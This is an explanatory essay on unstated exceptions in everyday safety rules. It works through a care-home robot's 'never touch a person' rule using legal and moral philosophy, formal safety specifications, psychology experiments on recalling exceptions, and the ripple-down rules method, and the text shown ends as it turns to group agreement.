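# Unstated exceptions in everyday safety rules

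## What "never touch a person" leaves unsaid

Everyday safety rules usually leave out part of what the speaker means. Someone who tells a child never to open the front door to a stranger would still want the child to open it to a firefighter, and would probably be surprised at having to say so. An *exception* to a rule is a situation in which the person who stated the rule would not want anyone to follow it, and the exception is *unstated* if that person did not mention it. Philosophers have written about unstated exceptions since Aristotle, and lawyers deal with them daily. They also became a technical problem when computer scientists began to write safety rules as formulas, because a computer applies a formula exactly as written.

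A care home is about to bring in a robot to carry meals and fetch things. The manager asks a resident's daughter what the robot must not do, and she answers that it must never touch a person, presumably because her father bruises easily and a motorised arm could hurt him. Her answer, the *touch rule*, is short and clear, and the six situations below test it.

| Case | What happens | What most speakers would presumably want |
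|---|---|---|
| Passer-by | A visitor walks past the robot. | Do not touch |
| Road | A resident steps towards a moving car, and the robot is near enough to hold them back. | Hold the resident back |
| Fall | A resident has fallen and asks the robot to help them up. | Help the resident up |
| Collapse | A resident is unconscious and not breathing. | Touch, to give first aid |
| Refusal | A resident has fallen, is awake and in no danger, and tells the robot not to touch them. | Do not touch |
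| False claim | A visitor says that a resident is having a seizure and must be held down. The resident is calm. | Do not touch |

The verdicts in the right-hand column are assumptions made for the example, not findings from a survey of relatives. A nurse might object to the one on Fall, because lifting someone with a broken hip can make the injury worse. But the touch rule, taken literally, forbids contact in all six cases, so it is wrong if even one of them calls for physical help.

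If the assumed verdicts are right, the rule gives the wrong answer in Road, Fall and Collapse. Refusal and False claim test for the opposite mistake, allowing touch that should be forbidden. Refusal differs from Fall mainly in what the resident asks for, so adding "unless the person has fallen" to the rule gives the wrong answer in Refusal. Adding "unless somebody reports an emergency" also fails, because any visitor could then get the robot to pin a resident down by lying.

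### Why the exceptions go unsaid

Official guidance for English schools states when a teacher may touch a pupil, but a daughter answering a manager's question may leave an exception out. She could do so for any of three reasons, and the reason affects how someone could find out what the exception was.

A daughter who says "never touch a person" leaves out exceptions that are too obvious to say. If her father falls and asks for a hand, somebody should give him one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* gives two examples of how people interpret silence. Someone solving a puzzle about crossing a river by canoe assumes there is no bridge, because nobody mentioned one. Someone checking an airline's database assumes that a flight not listed does not exist. A care worker will assume the daughter's rule is about ordinary days, since she mentioned nothing unusual. A computer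 will treat the rule more like the flight database and assume there are no exceptions, because she listed none.

She knows other exceptions but forgot to mention them. Perhaps she once took a first-aid course and knows that helping someone who is not breathing means pressing hard on their chest, but she was thinking about bruises when the manager asked. If she is shown Collapse, she will say at once that the robot should act. Psychologists have run experiments on this gap between knowing an exception and thinking of it.

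She has never considered some exceptions. If she pictures the robot in the lounge, she has no opinion about residents and traffic to leave out. She has to form one when somebody asks her about Road, and her answer may depend on how they describe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same difficulty for scientific laws, which have exceptions "that we have not yet encountered and may not be able to imagine". The reason a given exception goes unstated varies with the speaker, and a daughter whose father had already wandered into traffic would mention Road first.

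Aristotle proposed a test that works for all of these. In a passage that the legal theorist Giovanni Sartor quotes, he observes that a lawgiver must speak in general terms and so will miss some cases. Whoever applies the law should then correct the omission by ruling as the lawgiver would have if present. If the daughter had been standing at the roadside, she would have shouted to the robot to grab her father. The test's weakness is that somebody has to guess what she would have said, and a robot's designer, who has never met her, is badly placed to do so.

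### Rules that end in "unless"

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave lawyers a reason not to dismiss a rule like the daughter's as simply false. In a paper he read in 1949, he pointed out that a student of English contract law who has learnt the conditions for a valid contract still has to learn what can follow the word "unless". Ordinary English had no word for this feature, so he borrowed *defeasible* from property law, where it describes an interest in property that certain events would end but that otherwise stays intact. Loui (1995), in *Hart's Critics on Defeasible Concepts and Ascriptivism*, considers this perhaps the first clear statement of the idea. Critics received Hart's paper badly, but by Loui's account they found defeasibility the most agreeable part of it.

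A rule is defeasible when it holds in general but further information can set it aside. A condition that sets a rule aside is a *defeater*. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart wrote, "A rule that ends with the word 'unless …' is still a rule." His example was the duty to keep promises, which remains even when someone breaks a promise to visit a friend in order to look after a person who is dangerously ill.

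In *The Exception Proves the Rule*, the philosopher Richard Holton (2010) explains what this commits Hart to. A single counterexample refutes a plain universal statement, so such a statement can't have exceptions. Calling a case an exception concedes that the rule still holds elsewhere. Holton also distinguishes exceptions from vagueness. Whether a tray that brushes a sleeve counts as touching is a question about the word "touch", much like Hart's question of whether a child's bicycle is a vehicle under a ban on vehicles in the park. In Road, gripping a resident's arm is clearly touching, yet the rule still has an exception.

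Hart also held that nobody can list all the exceptions to such a rule. If he is right, "never touch a person unless" can't be completed with a full list, and "never touch a person unless there is reason to" is trivial. Holton instead makes the "unless" clause refer to other rules. In his first version, which he goes on to refine, one rule supersedes another when its conditions include all of the other's conditions and something more, and its verdict is incompatible with the other's. "Touching a person to keep them from under a car is not wrong" supersedes "touching a person is wrong" because it adds a condition and reverses the verdict. The original rule applies as long as no true rule supersedes it. This makes the rule harder to apply mechanically. To conclude that the robot must keep off, one must know both that it would be touching somebody and that nothing else about the situation matters.

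W. D. Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, had reached a similar position from moral philosophy. He imagines that he has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose and could prevent a serious accident by breaking his word. He would feel justified in breaking it, he explains, because he also has a duty to relieve distress, which in the circumstances is "more of a duty" than keeping the promise. Ross calls each a *prima facie* duty, meaning an act that would be one's actual duty if it were not also an act of some other morally significant kind. He set this view against Kant's, on which some duties admit no exception, just as "never touch a person" admits none if taken literally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) recounts that Kant would not allow a lie even to a murderer asking where one's friend is.

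On Ross's account, the reason against touching still applies in Road, but the reason for saving the resident outweighs it. That would explain why the robot should let go once the car has passed. Ross also thought the duty not to injure others was more stringent than the duty to do them good. A robot strong enough to lift a resident is strong enough to hurt one, so it should still lean somewhat towards not touching people, even after the daughter has admitted her exceptions. Ross gives no formula for how strong that leaning should be. He thinks we should study the situation as fully as possible and form a considered opinion, and "it is never more" than an opinion.

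### What a proof of safety would prove

A considered opinion is not much use to an engineer who must show in advance that the robot will behave safely. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that testing alone cannot give enough assurance for powerful or safety-critical systems, because testers can always miss a serious failure. They propose guarantees with three components. A *specification* is a formal statement of which of the system's effects are acceptable. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *verifier* is a program or procedure that checks a proof that the system meets its specification. In their scheme it also supplies the guarantee, which may be a proof or a bound on the probability of failure.

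The guarantee holds only relative to the world model. For the care home, the model would have to cover the corridors, the robot's arm, the road outside and the residents, whose movements nobody can predict exactly. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people by a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for all of them, which here would include a resident stepping off the kerb.

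Writing the touch rule as a specification takes a few symbols. Words such as *touch* and *danger* stand for statements that are true or false at a given moment; *touch* is true when the robot, by its own movement, makes contact with a person. The sign ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". A → B means "if A then B", without exception, and counts as true whenever A is false. A ⇒ B is weaker: "if A then presumably B". Sartor uses it for defeasible rules. Finally, *always* in front of a formula means that the formula holds at every moment while the robot is in service. The touch rule becomes:

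*always* ¬*touch*

In Road, *touch* is false when the resident is on the pavement beside the robot, when they step off the kerb, still within reach, and when the car hits them. The formula holds at every moment, so a robot that watches a resident walk into traffic meets its specification, and a verifier that certifies it as safe has made no error. A robot that stays switched off also meets the specification. This is true even if the world model includes the car and predicts the collision correctly, because the formula depends only on whether the robot touches someone.

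A better world model would not correct a wrong rule. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for mistakes in the model. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved over *n* steps will hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a robot that takes one step a second for a day, with ε at one in a million, that is about 92 per cent. This is a lower bound on the chance that the robot keeps the touch rule all day, and it does not account for the chance that the rule is wrong.

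Dalrymple and colleagues count this kind of failure, "a substantial gap between what was specified and what was intended", among the main difficulties of AI safety. They grade specifications from Level 0, which is no specification, to Level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every context. The touch rule belongs at about Level 3, a hand-written formula for a limited property that is fairly easy to express. Verifiers have a separate scale, which ends at Level 10 with a proof concise enough for people to read and check, so a Level 3 rule could have a Level 10 proof.

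Dalrymple and colleagues discuss "conservative" conditions, which aim to be sufficient for safety without being necessary. A ban on one kind of action is conservative only where that action is the source of the harm. Never touching anybody is therefore conservative in Passer-by but not in Road, where the danger comes from the car and not touching anyone does nothing to reduce it.

Nor does it help to leave the touch rule alone and put a rescue rule next to it:

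*always* ¬*touch* ∧ *always* (*danger* → *touch*)

Let *danger* be true when a resident is stepping in front of a car and the robot can reach them. If the world model allows that to happen whatever the robot does, no robot can satisfy both halves, and there is no proof for the verifier to check. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a household robot with a broader requirement, that it navigate safely around people and that no harm come to them. That would presumably cover Road. But the requirement is written in English, and they concede that "harm" is vague at the edges and hard to formalise. Refusal is one of the unclear cases, since people may disagree about whether leaving a man on the floor at his own request harms him.

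The formula is *monotonic* and the daughter's reasoning is not. In Sartor's definition, an inference method is monotonic when any conclusion that follows from a set of premises still follows after one adds more premises. Deduction is monotonic. From *always* ¬*touch* it follows that the robot must not touch the resident at the kerb, and adding facts about the car, its speed or the resident's poor hearing doesn't change that. In *non-monotonic* reasoning, a new fact can undo a conclusion. In the textbook example, people told that Tweety is a bird conclude that Tweety flies. When they learn that Tweety is a penguin, they withdraw that conclusion but still believe that birds fly. Similarly, the daughter first concludes from her own rule that the robot should leave her father alone, then withdraws that conclusion when she hears about the car, but she keeps the rule.

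Monotonic reasoning is attractive to a verifier because a result proved from the specification and the world model holds as long as those premises do, whatever else people learn. New information can overturn a non-monotonic conclusion, so anyone who relies on one needs to know how thoroughly people have looked for evidence against it.

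## How people judge exceptions, and why they do not list them

The daughter drops her conclusion about her father as soon as she hears about the car, but somebody else had to mention it. Psychologists have studied how people judge exceptions described to them and how many considerations people list unaided. People are much better at judging than at listing. Their judgments follow recognisable patterns, though they often disagree with one another. Their lists leave out about half of the considerations they would accept if they saw them, and they seldom notice that anything is missing.

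### Judging a case that somebody describes

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, studied a rule that nearly everyone knows, the one against cutting in line. They recruited 407 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept the 301 who passed an attention check. Each person read short stories set in one of three places: a deli (twelve stories), a queue for a bathroom (seven) or airport security (six). In every story, somebody wants to skip the queue for a stated reason. One customer has dropped his soup spoon and needs another, one is diabetic and urgently needs sugar, and one simply wants a sandwich. Participants answered yes or no to whether cutting in was acceptable.

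They also rated how cutting in would affect the person doing it, the first, middle and last person in the queue, and the queue as a whole, on a scale from −50 (a lot worse off) to +50 (a lot better off). Another question was how people would fare if everyone in that situation cut in. Awad and colleagues call this way of thinking *universalisation*.

Approval of cutting in line varied by degrees from story to story. If people had applied "no cutting in line" without exception, nearly everyone would have answered no to every story. A more refined rule might allow cutting in only for those who don't want the main thing the queue is for, so that a customer could ask for a spoon but not for a sandwich. If people had applied that rule, each story would have received either nearly unanimous approval or almost none. Awad and colleagues concluded that people were doing something more complicated than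 applying a simple rule.

Their data would also fit a group in which each person had a sharp rule, slightly different from everyone else's. Each participant gave a single yes or no per story, so an approval rate of 60 per cent means that four people in ten disagreed with the rest, and such a group would produce the same graded result. This second reading is more of a problem for the care home, because two relatives could both say "never touch a person", be quite sure what they meant, and give opposite answers on Fall.

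People's verdicts varied in partly predictable ways. The worse they thought the effects on others would be, the less often they approved, and answers to the universalisation question correlated most strongly with the verdicts. The stated reason for cutting in affected how people rated nearly all the consequences. Verdicts at the airport differed sharply from those at the deli and the bathroom, which did not differ detectably from each other. Awad and colleagues found no sign that the benefit to the person cutting in affected the verdicts. That is hard to reconcile with a story like the diabetic customer's, where the person's need seems to be the only reason for an exception. The same people gave both the ratings and the verdicts, so those who already disapproved may have rated the harm as greater for that reason, and the correlations don't show which came first.

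Awad and colleagues explain exceptions by two kinds of deliberate reasoning. In outcome-based reasoning, people set a rule aside because breaking it leads to a better result. Their example is pushing someone out of the path of a speeding train, which is the same as Road except for the vehicle. In agreement-based reasoning, people set a rule aside because the person it protects would consent, as when someone takes coffee grounds from a colleague who would be happy to share them. Fall is an exception mostly for the second reason, since the resident asks for help. Refusal shows why the designer needs to distinguish the two. Helping the man up might well leave him better off, but he has said no, and lifting the other resident was acceptable because that resident consented.

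They then drew the process as a network in which facts about the situation feed into estimates of the consequences, which feed into the verdict. A separate arrow runs directly from the place to the verdict, for people who decide, without considering anything else, that you don't cut in line at an airport. A robot that copied only the direct arrow would still follow the touch rule in Road.

Legal philosophers describe a similar conflict between a rule's text and its purpose. Lon Fuller, replying to Hart's example of a ban on vehicles in the park, asked about a military truck that local people wanted to mount there as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but it threatens nothing the ban presumably protects. *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida, 2020) asked ordinary people whether somebody had broken a rule in cases of this kind. In some cases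 an act broke the words of the rule without defeating its purpose, and in others it defeated the purpose while keeping to the words. Both text and purpose affected the answers, but text counted for more overall. Participants relied more on purpose when the conditions favoured a quick response and more on text when the conditions encouraged analysis.

Awad and colleagues propose what looks like the reverse, that people find exceptions by thinking slowly and follow rules by thinking fast, but the two teams asked different questions. Awad and colleagues asked whether an act was acceptable, while Struchiner and his co-authors asked whether it broke the rule. A person can say that the robot broke the touch rule in Road and also that it was right to do so. Anyone collecting exceptions from the daughter should therefore ask her what the robot ought to do. If they ask whether an act would break her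 rule, she may well say yes even when she wants the robot to do it.

People also reason from one exception to the next. In *On Reasoning with Default Rules and Exceptions*, Elio and Pelletier (1996) gave 69 people problems built on "usually" rules. In one, medical journals are usually in the health sciences library, but the journal *Cardiac News* is an exception because the Department of Medicine keeps it in a reading room. Participants had to say where a second journal, *Drug Developments*, was. Computer scientists who work on such rules had agreed on the benchmark answer that the second journal is in the library, because an exception for one journal has no bearing on another.

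Elio and Pelletier varied what the two journals had in common. One group of 23 was told of no similarity. Another was told of superficial similarities, such as light-blue covers. A third was told of features that could explain the exception: both journals were expensive, copies of both had gone missing, and graduate students in medicine consulted both every day. The proportion of answers that followed the rule was 0.70 with no similarity, 0.54 with superficial similarity and 0.45 with explanatory similarity. In the last group, few of those who abandoned the rule concluded that the second journal was also an exception. The proportion of "can't tell" answers was 0.21 in that group, compared with 0.07 in the group told of no similarity.

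The groups were small, and superficial features had more effect than they should have if people thought them irrelevant, which Elio and Pelletier could not explain. They also studied rules about where things are, such as which room a journal is in, where a mistake would hurt no one. Still, the result suggests that people attach a reason to an exception and apply it to similar cases. Once the daughter has agreed that the robot should hold a resident back from a car, she would probably expect it to do the same at the top of a staircase. A designer who records only "unless a car is coming" leaves out her reason, which also covers the stairs.

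### Coming up with a case unprompted

All these experiments gave people the cases to judge. The care-home manager asked an open question without giving any cases, so the daughter had to rely on *recall*, which means producing something from memory without being shown it. *Recognition*, which means identifying something once it is in front of you, is easier. For example, most people can recognise far more faces than they could describe.

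Denise Cummins and her colleagues studied how people recall exceptions to rules about cause and effect. The rule "if you press the brake, the car slows down" fails when the road is icy or someone has cut the brake line. Cummins calls such circumstances *disabling conditions*, and they do for a causal rule roughly what a defeater does for a rule of conduct. In a 1991 study, one group wrote down as many disabling conditions as they could for several rules. Another group judged simple arguments based on the same rules, such as "the driver pressed the brake, so the car slowed down". They accepted the conclusion less readily when the rule had many disabling conditions, although no one had mentioned any. Disabling conditions therefore seem to affect people's confidence in a rule even when nobody asks for a list.

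Mentioning a possible exception just once can have a much larger effect. Ruth Byrne (1989), in *Suppressing Valid Inferences with Conditionals*, told people that a student has an essay to write, and that if she has an essay to write, she will study late in the library. Of those told only this, 96 per cent concluded that she would study late. Of those who also read that if the library stays open, she will study late in the library, only 38 per cent did. Byrne told neither group that the library was closed. Everybody in the first group knew that libraries close, but they had no reason to think about it. This is the *suppression task*, and it resembles what happens when somebody tells the daughter about the car.

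*Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) measured how much people leave out when they are trying to be complete, which neither of the experiments above did. It covered people's aims in a decision, not exceptions to a rule. Participants first wrote down every aim that mattered to them, then ticked the ones that mattered on a master list of about thirty possible aims. Finally, they matched the ticked aims to their own list. Any ticked aim without a match was one they had recognised but failed to recall.

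| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Choice of business school, already made | Choice of business school, already made | Choice of summer internship, still open |
| Participants analysed | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Aims ticked on the master list (average) | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Of these, on the person's own list | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Of these, recognised only | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
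| People who had missed at least one of their own top five | 71% | 79% | Not measured |

In all three studies, business students thinking about their own careers left out more than half of the aims they later claimed as their own. This happened even in the third study, where they had a week to think, encouragement to consult other people and a reminder email halfway through. In the second study, 35 per cent failed to list the aim that, a week later, they ranked most important.

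Because ticking a box takes little effort, Bond and colleagues' third study tested whether people tick aims they hardly care about by asking them to rate each aim from 1 to 9. Aims that people had recalled averaged 7.4, and aims they had only recognised averaged 6.8. For comparison, "helps me improve my communication skills", which only five people had ticked, scored 4.7, and an invented aim that no participant had mentioned, the chance to mentor other employees, scored 2.9. Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the omissions. If it did, people who wrote short lists in the first study would have gone on to recognise more aims than people who wrote long ones, but they did not. Bond and colleagues also think their method overstated how much participants had recalled, because some matched items very generously. One person counted "has a multicultural and multidisciplinary group of coworkers"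 as having already covered meeting senior managers.

If exceptions behave like aims, a daughter who names Road and Fall when asked has probably left out a couple more that she would accept, and Collapse could easily be one of them. The comparison is rough, and two differences suggest that the shortfall would be larger for exceptions. Someone choosing a business school has already weighed most of the relevant aims, whereas the daughter may never have thought about robots and seizures. And if Hart was right, a master list of exceptions, unlike a master list of aims, cannot be fairly complete.

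The daughter is also unlikely to notice the gap. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) is about a diagram that engineers use to work out how a system might fail. A fault tree puts the failure at the top and sorts its possible causes into branches underneath. The tree in the study was for a car that fails to start, with branches for such things as the ignition system, the fuel system and vandalism, and a final branch for all other problems. In one version of the experiment, garage mechanics imagined 100 cars that would not start and estimated how many of the failures belonged to each branch. One group saw the full tree, and a second group saw a tree with three major branches removed.

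Redrawing the diagram does not change why cars fail to start, so if the first group put 40 of the 100 failures under those three branches, the second group should have moved about 40 failures to "all other problems". The mechanics moved only about half that many, and people who were not mechanics did worse. Even people who repaired ignition systems for a living largely overlooked causes that the diagram did not show. In a later pair of experiments on the same effect, reported in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people with more knowledge of the subject were also less biased but still failed to adjust fully.

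It is less clear why people behave this way. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, set out to test three explanations: the missing causes don't come to mind (availability), people are unsure which branch a cause belongs to (ambiguity), or the tree looks credible, so they trust whoever drew it to have included everything important (credibility). Credibility matters most for written safety rules. A reviewer may ask what happens in an emergency if a rule has no exceptions, but a rule with three sensible exceptions looks finished, so the reviewer may be less likely to ask about a fourth. Adding Road, Fall and Collapse to the touch rule could therefore make it harder to notice that nobody has thought about a resident who is choking.

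Some prompts help people recall more. *Improving the generation of decision objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) gives two reasons why people's lists are short. They may not think broadly enough, and so miss whole categories, or they may not think deeply enough within the categories they consider. In three experiments, people wrote longer lists of equal quality when they were given the names of categories, or when they were warned that important items were missing and challenged to do better. Showing them sample items helped less. The manager might therefore do better to ask the daughter separately about medical emergencies, traffic and requests for help than to offer Road as an example and ask for more like it. It also seems worth telling her firmly that her first answer is bound to be incomplete, even if this is slightly rude.

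### Standards that change as people use them

Research on how people grade the output of language models, the programs behind chatbots, makes it less certain that people already have the exceptions in mind and would state them if prompted well enough, as the evidence so far suggests. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool to help developers write automatic checks on such output. Nine practitioners tried it for up to 40 minutes each. The supplied task, which one of them changed, was to have a model pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and describe each in a sentence. The tool suggested criteria for a good answer, and the practitioners could edit them, add to them and grade answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

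The practitioners needed criteria to grade, but grading changed their criteria. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Sometimes practitioners met a new kind of bad answer and wanted to add a criterion for it. Other times they kept a criterion's wording but changed what they meant by it. Two practitioners at first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how the answers varied, they decided it was enough if most of the entries were proper nouns.

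People can agree on a short rule and mean different things by it. All nine practitioners wanted no entries with hashtags, but for a tweet containing #Nike, one did not want Nike in the answer at all, while another wanted Nike without the # sign. The tool gave both the same check for the # character, which satisfied only one of them. The daughter and the manager could likewise agree word for word on "never touch a person" and discover their disagreement only when a resident falls.

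Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria. People changed their criteria in response to the particular answers they saw, so new answers could always change them again. They compare this with courts, where new cases keep arriving and the standards are never quite settled, and with teachers, who often revise a marking scheme after seeing their students' mistakes. The study was small, recruited volunteers through Twitter, and had no comparison group that kept its criteria fixed. It shows that criteria can drift, but not how common drift is or whether it would have stopped.

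Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) looked for drift more deliberately in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*. They asked experts and ordinary users in nutrition and mathematics teaching, and five language models, to write criteria after reading only the instructions to the model, and again after reading its answers. The criteria drifted between the two stages and became more alike, because both people and models now based them on features they could see in the answers. Much of the experts' distinctive contribution came at the first stage, when they wrote criteria meant to prevent misconceptions and serve a learner's long-term interests. The researchers warn that criteria written after reading the answers, at least by language models, may be fitted to flawed answers. In the same way, a relative who sees only cases in which the robot fetches things in the lounge could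 end up with detailed views about tea trolleys and none about the road.

### Whether a case reveals a view or creates one

When the daughter considers the Road case and says the robot should grab her father, she may be reporting a view she already held or forming one on the spot. If she already held it, the designer's task is like a search that ends once the designer has found every exception. If she is forming it, her answer depends partly on what the designer chose to show her and how, and a different set of cases might have led her to a different rule.

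People probably have some exceptions in mind before anyone asks and work out others when asked. The daughter presumably already had the exceptions she forgot or thought too obvious to mention. The Road case may be new to her, but she already wants her father alive. She has to work out whether that outweighs the risk of a motorised arm gripping him.

The experiments described above offer some evidence for both revealing and creation, but they do not settle the matter. The business students' low rating for the invented aim supports revealing, because it shows that they did not adopt everything they were shown. Their high ratings for recognised aims are weaker evidence, since a person who had just seen an attractive aim for the first time might also rate it highly. The changing proper-noun criterion looks more like creation, since the practitioners lowered their standard after seeing the model's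 output, but they may have wanted "mostly proper nouns" from the start and worded it badly. Szymanski and colleagues' finding that people agreed more after seeing the answers is ambiguous, because the same answers could have reminded everyone of the same old concern or given them all the same new one.

Awad and colleagues came closest to a direct test, although they designed it for another purpose. Half of their participants judged whether cutting in was acceptable before rating the consequences, and the other half did so afterwards. If thinking carefully about the people in the queue created a view, the two groups should have given different verdicts. The researchers found no difference in any of the 25 stories, and suggest that people had already considered the consequences before being asked to rate them. But the study divided some 300 people among three places and two orders, so only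 about 50 answered each story in each order. With groups that small, it would miss a shift of 20 percentage points on an evenly divided story about half the time. People also already have views on queues, so the same test on robots and falls could come out differently.

A better test would vary the cases. Researchers could show one group of relatives Fall and then Refusal, and show another group the same cases in the opposite order. Both groups would then judge Collapse, where the resident can neither ask for help nor refuse it. If the relatives already had a view about unconscious people, the order should make little difference. If many in the second group want the robot to keep its distance because a man on the floor has just told it to, the order has helped shape their rule. A stricter version would show each group different cases and compare the rules they end up with.

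Researchers could also ask the same relatives about a case twice, a month apart, describing it first as "the robot seizes a resident by the arm" and then as "the robot keeps a resident from stepping into traffic." If the relatives already had a view, their answer should stay the same. A different answer would suggest that they had based it partly on the description. An unchanged answer is weaker evidence of an existing view than it seems, because people remember what they said and like to be consistent. One practitioner in the grading study twice marked an answer as bad just to be consistent with earlier grades.

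The most convincing evidence would date from before the daughter was asked. Someone who knows her well could write down in advance what she would say about each of the six cases, which is Aristotle's test with a friend in place of the judge. Her past conduct would also help. If she has grabbed her father by the sleeve at a kerb before, or told a carer off for helping him up when he had said no, then the case is reminding her of a view she already held. Her own report that she had always thought so would be weaker evidence, because people who have just learned an answer tend to believe they already knew it.

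## Collecting exceptions by showing people cases

People are far better at judging cases than at listing exceptions unprompted, so the obvious way to complete the touch rule is to show the daughter cases and record her verdicts. To turn those verdicts into a rule, someone still has to decide which feature of Road justified the exception, how widely that exception applies, and what to do when the daughter's brother disagrees with her.

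### Correcting a rule one case at a time

*Ripple-down rules* is a method for building an expert system, a program that applies a specialist's rules to cases. Paul Compton and R. Jansen described it in the late 1980s, after years of trouble with a program at the Garvan Institute in Sydney that added clinical comments to patients' biochemistry reports. Richards (2009) explains the procedure in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*. The system starts with a default rule that always applies, and uses it to judge a case. If the expert agrees with the verdict, nothing changes. If she disagrees, she gives the right verdict and picks a feature that separates this case from the one stored with the rule that gave the wrong verdict. The system makes that feature the condition of a new rule, attaches the rule only at the point of the mistake, and stores the new case with it. Compton and Jansen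 call the stored cases *cornerstone cases*. In the purest form of the method, people only add exceptions and never edit or delete a rule.

Let the touch rule be the default, rule 0, with Passer-by stored beside it. The daughter then meets the six cases in order.

In Passer-by, rule 0 tells the robot not to touch the visitor, and she agrees.

In Road, rule 0 is still the only rule, so the robot would let the car hit the resident. She objects. When asked how Road differs from Passer-by, she answers that the resident is stepping in front of a car, and this becomes rule 1.

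There is no car in Fall, so rule 1 does not apply and the verdict comes from rule 0 again. She now has to distinguish Fall from Passer-by. The visitor in Passer-by was walking and the resident in Fall has fallen, so she picks "has fallen" as the condition for a new rule 2. The system will try rule 2 whenever rule 1 does not apply.

In Collapse the resident is lying on the floor, so under rule 2 the robot would try to help an unconscious person to their feet. The obvious difference from Fall is that this resident is not breathing. Rule 3 becomes an exception to rule 2.

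In Refusal, rule 2 applies again and rule 3 does not, so the robot would lift a man who has told it to keep off. The daughter compares him with the resident in Fall, who asked for help, and cites his refusal as the difference. This leads to rule 4, an exception to an exception, which gives the same verdict as rule 0.

In False claim there is no car and nobody has fallen. The robot falls back on rule 0 and leaves the calm resident alone, which is right, so she adds nothing. The finished tree looks like this, with the stored case in brackets:

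- Rule 0: do not touch anyone (Passer-by)
  - Rule 1, an exception to rule 0: if someone is stepping in front of a car, hold them back (Road)
  - Rule 2, an exception to rule 0, tried only if rule 1 fails: if someone has fallen, help them up (Fall)
    - Rule 3, an exception to rule 2: if they are not breathing, give first aid (Collapse)
    - Rule 4, an exception to rule 2, tried only if rule 3 fails: if they tell the robot not to touch them, do not touch (Refusal)

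The system works down the tree, and the last rule that applies gives the verdict. All six verdicts are right. The condition "has fallen" was too broad, but the daughter did not have to notice that at the time, because Collapse and Refusal corrected it.

Attaching each exception at one point also has a drawback. A new rule about falls cannot change the verdict in Road, which is what the designer wants. But if a resident stops breathing in an armchair, nobody has fallen, so the robot never reaches rule 3 and does nothing. The right answer in False claim is also partly luck. If a real seizure had come up earlier, and the daughter had allowed contact because "a visitor reports a seizure", the visitor's lie would now work.

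Whenever somebody adds a rule, the system also rechecks every cornerstone case and rejects the rule if it would change a stored verdict. This protects earlier decisions from accidental changes, but it assumes those decisions were right, and criteria drift undermines that assumption. If Refusal makes the daughter wonder whether the robot should be lifting anybody at all, a strict ripple-down system can record her doubt only as another exception.

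### Why the expert names a difference and not a rule

Compton and Jansen gave a reason to ask how two cases differ instead of asking directly for the daughter's rule. They thought an expert could not answer the direct question. In *Ripple Down Rules*, Compton summarises their 1990 paper as saying that experts can never explain how they reach a conclusion, and instead justify it as correct in a particular context. If so, anyone who wants the knowledge has to collect it gradually, from cases.

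The argument came from watching specialists correct the Garvan program. Kang, Preston and Compton report in *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules* that the justification changed with the context in which it was requested. The daughter would probably do the same. She would mention the car if asked how Road differs from Passer-by, but if asked how it differs from a resident waiting at the kerb while traffic goes past, she would say that the resident in Road has stepped off the kerb. Both are good reasons for the same verdict. If a designer took the first as her complete rule, the robot would grab everyone who waits to cross.

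The word "never" is stronger than such observations can support. A nurse who follows a written first-aid protocol can recite it, and the protocol is how she reached her decision. The method needs only the weaker claim that people answer more reliably when they compare two cases than when they state a general rule, which an experiment could test. *Assessing Responses to Situated Cognition* counts ripple-down rules among the tools inspired by the view that knowledge depends on context, and calls for an experiment on how effective they are. The simulations that Kang and colleagues ran do not provide that test, because their simulated expert was a second program that took its reasons from a fixed set of rules. Compton and Jansen's point was that human experts do not work that way.

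### The pathology laboratory

The method's best-known early success is PEIRS, a system that added interpretive comments to chemical pathology reports, including those on thyroid function and blood gases. According to Kang and colleagues, it went into routine use with about 200 rules and had grown to about 1,800 when they wrote. Compton, in *Paul Compton's home page*, puts the total at 2,000. By either count, roughly nine in ten rules came from reports that came in after the system was in use. The laboratory needed a programmer only at the start, to model the data, and an expert added every rule.

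In nine months of operation the team created more than 950 rules, about five per working day, and a staff pathologist did all the maintenance as part of his routine duties. In the commercial systems that followed, a pathologist takes a median of one or two minutes to add a rule. Pathologists who object to a comment have already noticed what is odd about the report, so they only have to select it on the screen.

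These figures show that a busy specialist will keep correcting a system for years. They are weaker evidence of accuracy, since the number of rules reflects how often the pathologist disagreed with PEIRS, not how often the final comments were right. PEIRS also worked in easier conditions than a care home's, because somebody can read a comment before a doctor acts on it, while nobody can review the robot's decision in Road before the car arrives. The daughter would therefore have to judge described or simulated cases in advance. Compton and his co-workers allow for hypothetical cases, but they also found that experts' answers become rather speculative when the data fall outside their experience. The daughter has never seen a robot grab anyone, so her answers may be more speculative than those of a pathologist who has seen thousands of thyroid results.

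### When a group has to agree

Each correction to a ripple-down tree relies on one person's judgment, but residents, other relatives and nurses might all object to the touch rule at different points. Robot designers can consult such people through the SLEEC process, which covers social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2025) took a more informal approach in *PolicyCraft*, building a website where a community writes its own policies by arguing over cases.

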